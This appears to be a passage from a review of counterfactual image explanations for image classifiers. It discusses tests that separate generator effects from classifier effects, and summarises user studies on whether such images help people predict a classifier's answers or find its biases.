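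Swapping the generator can help separate its effects from the classifier's. In StylEx's retina results, the search failed on every image with one generator and succeeded on every image with another, so the fault lay with the first generator. A feature that appears with two different generators is less likely to be a quirk of either, but if both learned from the same photographs, they probably share the same correlations. A better test of the 17% figure in the hair-colour experiment would use a generator trained on equal numbers of blond and black-haired men and women. If the figure fell sharply for the same classifier, much of it had come from the original generator.

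**Randomising the classifier.** Shih and colleagues replaced a digit classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. The pictures from the GAN trained with the classifier changed as more layers were randomised. Those from a separately trained GAN hardly changed, so they can't have been specific to the classifier. This result shouldn't count against every fixed generator. The separate GAN had its own class discriminator and never received any signal from the classifier, whereas a latent search such as xGEMs uses the classifier at every step. The test would still be useful for such a search. If a search guided by a random classifier produced an equally convincing change of class, the change would have to come from the generator. Passing the test shows only that the pictures depend on the classifier in some way, and adversarial noise would pass it too.

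**Transfer to a retrained classifier.** This test detects changes that exploit the peculiarities of one network, as most of DiME's did on the smile task with the copyright tag. It can't detect correlated changes, because a face with blonder hair and unneeded lipstick would flip the retrained classifier's prediction too. Edits that He and Gori made without any classifier still flipped one's prediction. A failed transfer is also ambiguous, since the images may correctly show something that only the first classifier does.

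**Planting a known shortcut** lets researchers check the images against a feature they know the classifier should respond to. The biased hair-colour classifier and the copyright tag are examples. It is just as useful to plant a feature that the classifier has no reason to use, as Shih and colleagues did with the coloured digits, and check that the method doesn't change it.

A method that reveals a copyright tag can find a shortcut that is easy to see and draw, but it might still miss the traces of a particular scanner. A harder test would plant a shortcut that the generator is known to draw badly, such as a faint texture, and record whether the search clearly fails or produces a convincing sequence of images that shows a different change.

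## Do people understand a classifier better after seeing the images?

Viewers can misunderstand a classifier even when a sequence of images shows exactly what it responds to. Checking whether they do requires an experiment with people, and few researchers run one. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user evaluation. Most of the user tests they review used tables instead of images.

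### Liking, predicting and finding errors

In some studies, people rate how clear or satisfying they find an explanation. In others, they predict the classifier's answers or look for its errors, such as a reliance on the background. Only these prediction and error-finding tasks test understanding, because people's answers can be checked against the classifier's behaviour. Someone may like an explanation without understanding the classifier, just because it shows what they expected to see.

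Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which an app advised people on insulin treatment. Counterfactual explanations did not improve people's predictions, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. Asking people whether they would use a system is also a poor way to measure whether they understand it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues found that people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

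Many studies with human participants test only the pictures, using tasks that people can do without knowing anything about a classifier. Volunteers in the DiG-IN comparison rated image quality, and those in the StylEx study had to recognise an attribute. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, five ophthalmologists sorted retinal images into healthy and diseased. They correctly sorted 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactual ones, so the changes made clinical sense. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists rated generated mammograms for realism.

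Teaching experiments come closer to answering this question, but they test whether people learn the classes rather than whether they understand the classifier. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, taught people to tell bird species apart by marking the regions that would have to change. According to Delaney and colleagues, the 26 participants were right 77.8% of the time with these explanations and 71.1% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) reports that generated transitions between classes helped people tell the classes apart in fields such as butterflies and retinal disease. A person could learn to recognise butterflies this way without learning that a particular classifier relies on the leaf behind them.

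### Predicting the classifier's answers

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) adapted the idea behind xGEMs to film reviews and census records. The program finds a nearby input on the other side of the decision boundary, then edits the original into it one change at a time, starting with the change that affects the model's score least. Participants saw at most the last four steps, with the score at each.

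Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 usable responses across five kinds of explanation. In one test they studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test they predicted how the model would answer an altered version of an input, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so knowing the true label didn't help.

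After people saw the boundary paths, their accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points on reviews, from an average of about 63%, and rose by 5.3 points on census records, from about 71%. Neither change was statistically significant. The 95% intervals run from about −15 to +11 points for reviews and from −5 to +15 for census records, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit. LIME, a simpler explanation method that lists a few features with their weights, raised accuracy on the census records by 11 points.

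One review shows why a path may not help. The model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film positive, and the path ended at the negative "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". Participants had to predict the model's answer to a different edit, in which the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". A path shows one place where the model's answer changes, so it's hard to tell from the path what happens in another direction.

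Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. Their results on paths are only indirect evidence about images, because no generator kept the edited reviews plausible and people can compare two pictures much faster than two sentences.

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, ran a prediction test with images. Their classifier sorts small pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset into ankle boots and sneakers. Besides counterfactual images, they generated "alterfactual" ones, which change a picture as much as possible without changing the classifier's answer or the picture's distance from the decision boundary. An alterfactual image might change a boot's colour and shaft width to show that neither affects the answer.

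They divided 131 people aged 18 to 29 into four groups, which saw no explanation, counterfactual images, alterfactual images or both. Each person predicted the classifier's answer for eight pictures, four of which it had got wrong. Counterfactual images alone did not significantly improve predictions compared with no explanation (an effect of 0.28 standard deviations). Alterfactual images alone improved them by 0.79 standard deviations, and both kinds together by 0.97. Average satisfaction was nevertheless almost the same in the three groups that saw explanations, between 3.54 and 3.65 out of 5.

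The groups did not differ in how well they judged which features mattered overall. The group without explanations already did well on this question, probably because people know what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker. Mertes and colleagues also had to infer the right answers from other explanation methods, so they couldn't be sure those answers were correct.

The prediction result may overstate how well people understood the classifier, because they saw an explanation of the same picture whose classification they had to predict. An alterfactual image stays in the class that the classifier chose, and the training pushes it to look like a member of that class, so a viewer could tell the answer from the image alone. A counterfactual image also reveals the answer, but the viewer has to reverse the class it shows. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem in their first test by asking people to predict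 different examples from the ones explained.

The same problem affects *GANterfactual*, an earlier study from the same group. Mertes and colleagues cite it as evidence that counterfactual images can beat heatmaps for both understanding and satisfaction. In the study, 118 people, nearly all without medical experience, predicted a pneumonia classifier's answers for 12 chest X-rays. If the lungs become clearer in the counterfactual image, the classifier must have answered "pneumonia", and a heatmap offers no such clue. The study also had no group without explanations.

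### Finding a known bias

Sixt and colleagues tested whether people could find out which features a classifier used. They made a dataset of two abstract animals built from blocks, one with its legs turned inwards and the other outwards. They linked body colour and block shape to the class, and left background colour and posture unrelated to it. Because a program draws the animals, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the classifier.

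Their classifier is an invertible network that also serves as the generator. It turns a picture into a code $z$ and computes the score $w\cdot z+b$. To make a counterfactual, they add $\alpha w$ to the code, which raises the score by exactly $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$. They then run the network backwards to get the new picture, so no separate encoder or generator can distort it. Each row of pictures shows one animal as its code moves across the boundary.

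The study compared these counterfactual rows with a plain grid of example pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. Both displays had 50 pictures. Participants, who all held academic degrees, watched training videos and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Of 240 people, 192 gave usable answers, 62 in the counterfactual group and 71 in the grid group. The other 59 saw a third kind of explanation, based on automatically discovered concepts, and scored 32%, well below what guessing would give.

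| Attribute | Right answer | Classifier's answer flips when only this changes | Correct with grid | Correct with counterfactual rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 41.7% | 86% | 100% |
| Body colour | Relevant | 7.1% | 59% | 82% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 3.9% | 93% | 90% |
| Background colour | Irrelevant | 2.6% | 96% | 79% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | About 3.5% | 70% | 71% |

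Altering shape or posture changes the classifier's answer about equally often, but only altering shape tends to move the score in a consistent direction.

Overall, people were right 84.5% of the time with counterfactual rows and 80.8% with the grid, which is not a significant difference. But the rows helped with colour, the bias people had most trouble finding in the grid. Both kinds of animal came in both colours, and many participants dismissed colour because they expected a rule without exceptions. In a counterfactual row, the same animal changes colour as it crosses the boundary, which probably makes the link easier to see.

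The rows worked less well for the background, which changed slightly along with everything else. A separate network measured an average change of 0.045 in the background, compared with 0.44 in body colour, on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty-one participants said they noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. A fixed generator trained on photographs often makes much larger incidental changes, such as altering a face's apparent gender along with its hair, so it could mislead more people.

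The study can't show whether people would notice a bias they hadn't thought of, because it told participants which five attributes to judge. Blocks are also much simpler than photographs.

### Gifsplanation

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested an animated sequence on radiologists. Their method uses an autoencoder with an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, trained on chest X-rays without any classifier. It encodes an X-ray as $z=E(x)$, computes the gradient of the classifier's output $f$ once, and moves the code along it:

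$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda=D(z_\lambda)$$

A positive $\lambda$ exaggerates the features behind the prediction and a negative one removes them. The path is a straight line because the gradient is computed only once, whereas plain descent recomputes it at every step. In the parabola example, the slope at $z=0.5$ is 2, so $z_\lambda=0.5+2\lambda$ and the path crosses the boundary at $\lambda=0.25$. Decoding a range of $\lambda$ values gives a short looping video, and the largest change at each pixel gives a heatmap.

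Cohen and colleagues settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. With a large code, scattered spots changed but the disease did not clearly vary, and with a very small one, details such as the ribs disappeared.

They chose the range of $\lambda$ so that the prediction fell by 30% and rose by 5%. An X-ray that starts at 0.9 would end at 0.6 or slightly above, which is still positive, so some of these videos may never cross the boundary. The search code printed in the paper instead allows a fall of 0.5, which would take this X-ray across the boundary.

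Encoding also changed the predictions. Across three classifiers, the average prediction fell by 0.12 for X-rays that showed the disease and by 0.04 for those that didn't. For the classifier in the reader study, the average prediction for X-rays with a lung mass fell from 0.61 to 0.49, crossing the threshold of 0.5 before the method changed anything.

Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, each judged 240 X-rays that the classifier had labelled positive for one of six findings. Half of these predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with three ordinary gradient heatmaps and once with the video and its heatmap, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

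With the video, the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on average ($p=0.01$). Their confidence in wrong predictions, which should have fallen, rose by 0.04, which was not significant. The videos therefore didn't help them overall to notice the classifier's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues raise the concern of overconfidence, though they add that some of the labels may be wrong.

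*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) also reports the same results for each finding. For lung masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. In some wrong predictions, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass, and the video made this obvious by shrinking the port. One radiologist also came to suspect that the classifier sometimes predicted a collapsed lung just because the image showed a chest tube. A sequence ought to reveal errors like these. However, the figures for each finding rest on only 20 correct and 20 wrong predictions.

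The study had only two readers, so it is weak evidence about radiologists in general. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether either display was better than the X-ray and the prediction alone. Confidence is an indirect measure, since the readers never had to decide whether to accept a prediction.

### The changes that people make themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce the counterfactual images themselves. Forty-two computer science students used a digital pen and eraser to edit 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had got wrong, to help the program label them correctly. Five more did the same with 30 doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. The researchers compared the average human edit for each image with the results of four methods, including the pixel search of Wachter and colleagues and the latent search REVISE.

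People changed the digits much more than the pixel search did, even when the instructions asked for the smallest possible changes. They added meaningful parts. For example, when the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people drew rotor blades, whereas the programs changed a few pixels or failed to find an answer. REVISE changed the digits about as much as people did, but the classifier's average confidence in the intended class was only 0.33 for REVISE, compared with 0.94 for human edits and 0.62 for the pixel search.

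Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical member of the new class, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Participants drew what they thought would correct the program, and their drawings reflect their own idea of a 5 or a helicopter. They didn't choose between human and machine images or use either to predict the classifier's answers. A typical helicopter may be easy to recognise, but it can include changes that weren't needed to flip the classifier's answer, as the galaxies did after LeapFactual's extra leaps.

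### A whole sequence or two pictures?

No published study appears to have compared a full trajectory with only its first and last image. Cohen and colleagues compared their videos with heatmaps, and Sixt and colleagues compared their rows of images with unrelated examples. Hase and Bansal showed up to four steps in one condition and only the final set of changes in another, but the second condition also included three other explanations. *GANterfactual* let people move a slider from the original image to the counterfactual, but the slider only faded one into the other, so the frames in between did not follow a path through the generator's latent space.

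Seeing more images may not help people understand a classifier. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people could edit six parts of a bird and watch how the prediction and its explanation changed. Half of them found this overwhelming, and their ratings of how well they understood the model were no higher than with static explanations. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study couldn't test whether anyone understood a real classifier. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and put it back before trying another. People can't do this with an ordinary trajectory, because several features change together.

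The materials of Sixt and colleagues would suit the missing comparison, because the right answers are known and the study is public. One group could see full rows of pictures and another only the two ends of each row. If each group saw 50 pictures, the first would see ten rows of five and the second 25 pairs, so the second group might learn more from the extra animals than it lost without the pictures in between. A third group that saw ten pairs would separate the two effects. Sixt and colleagues estimate that testing one new condition against their grid would cost about £1,400.
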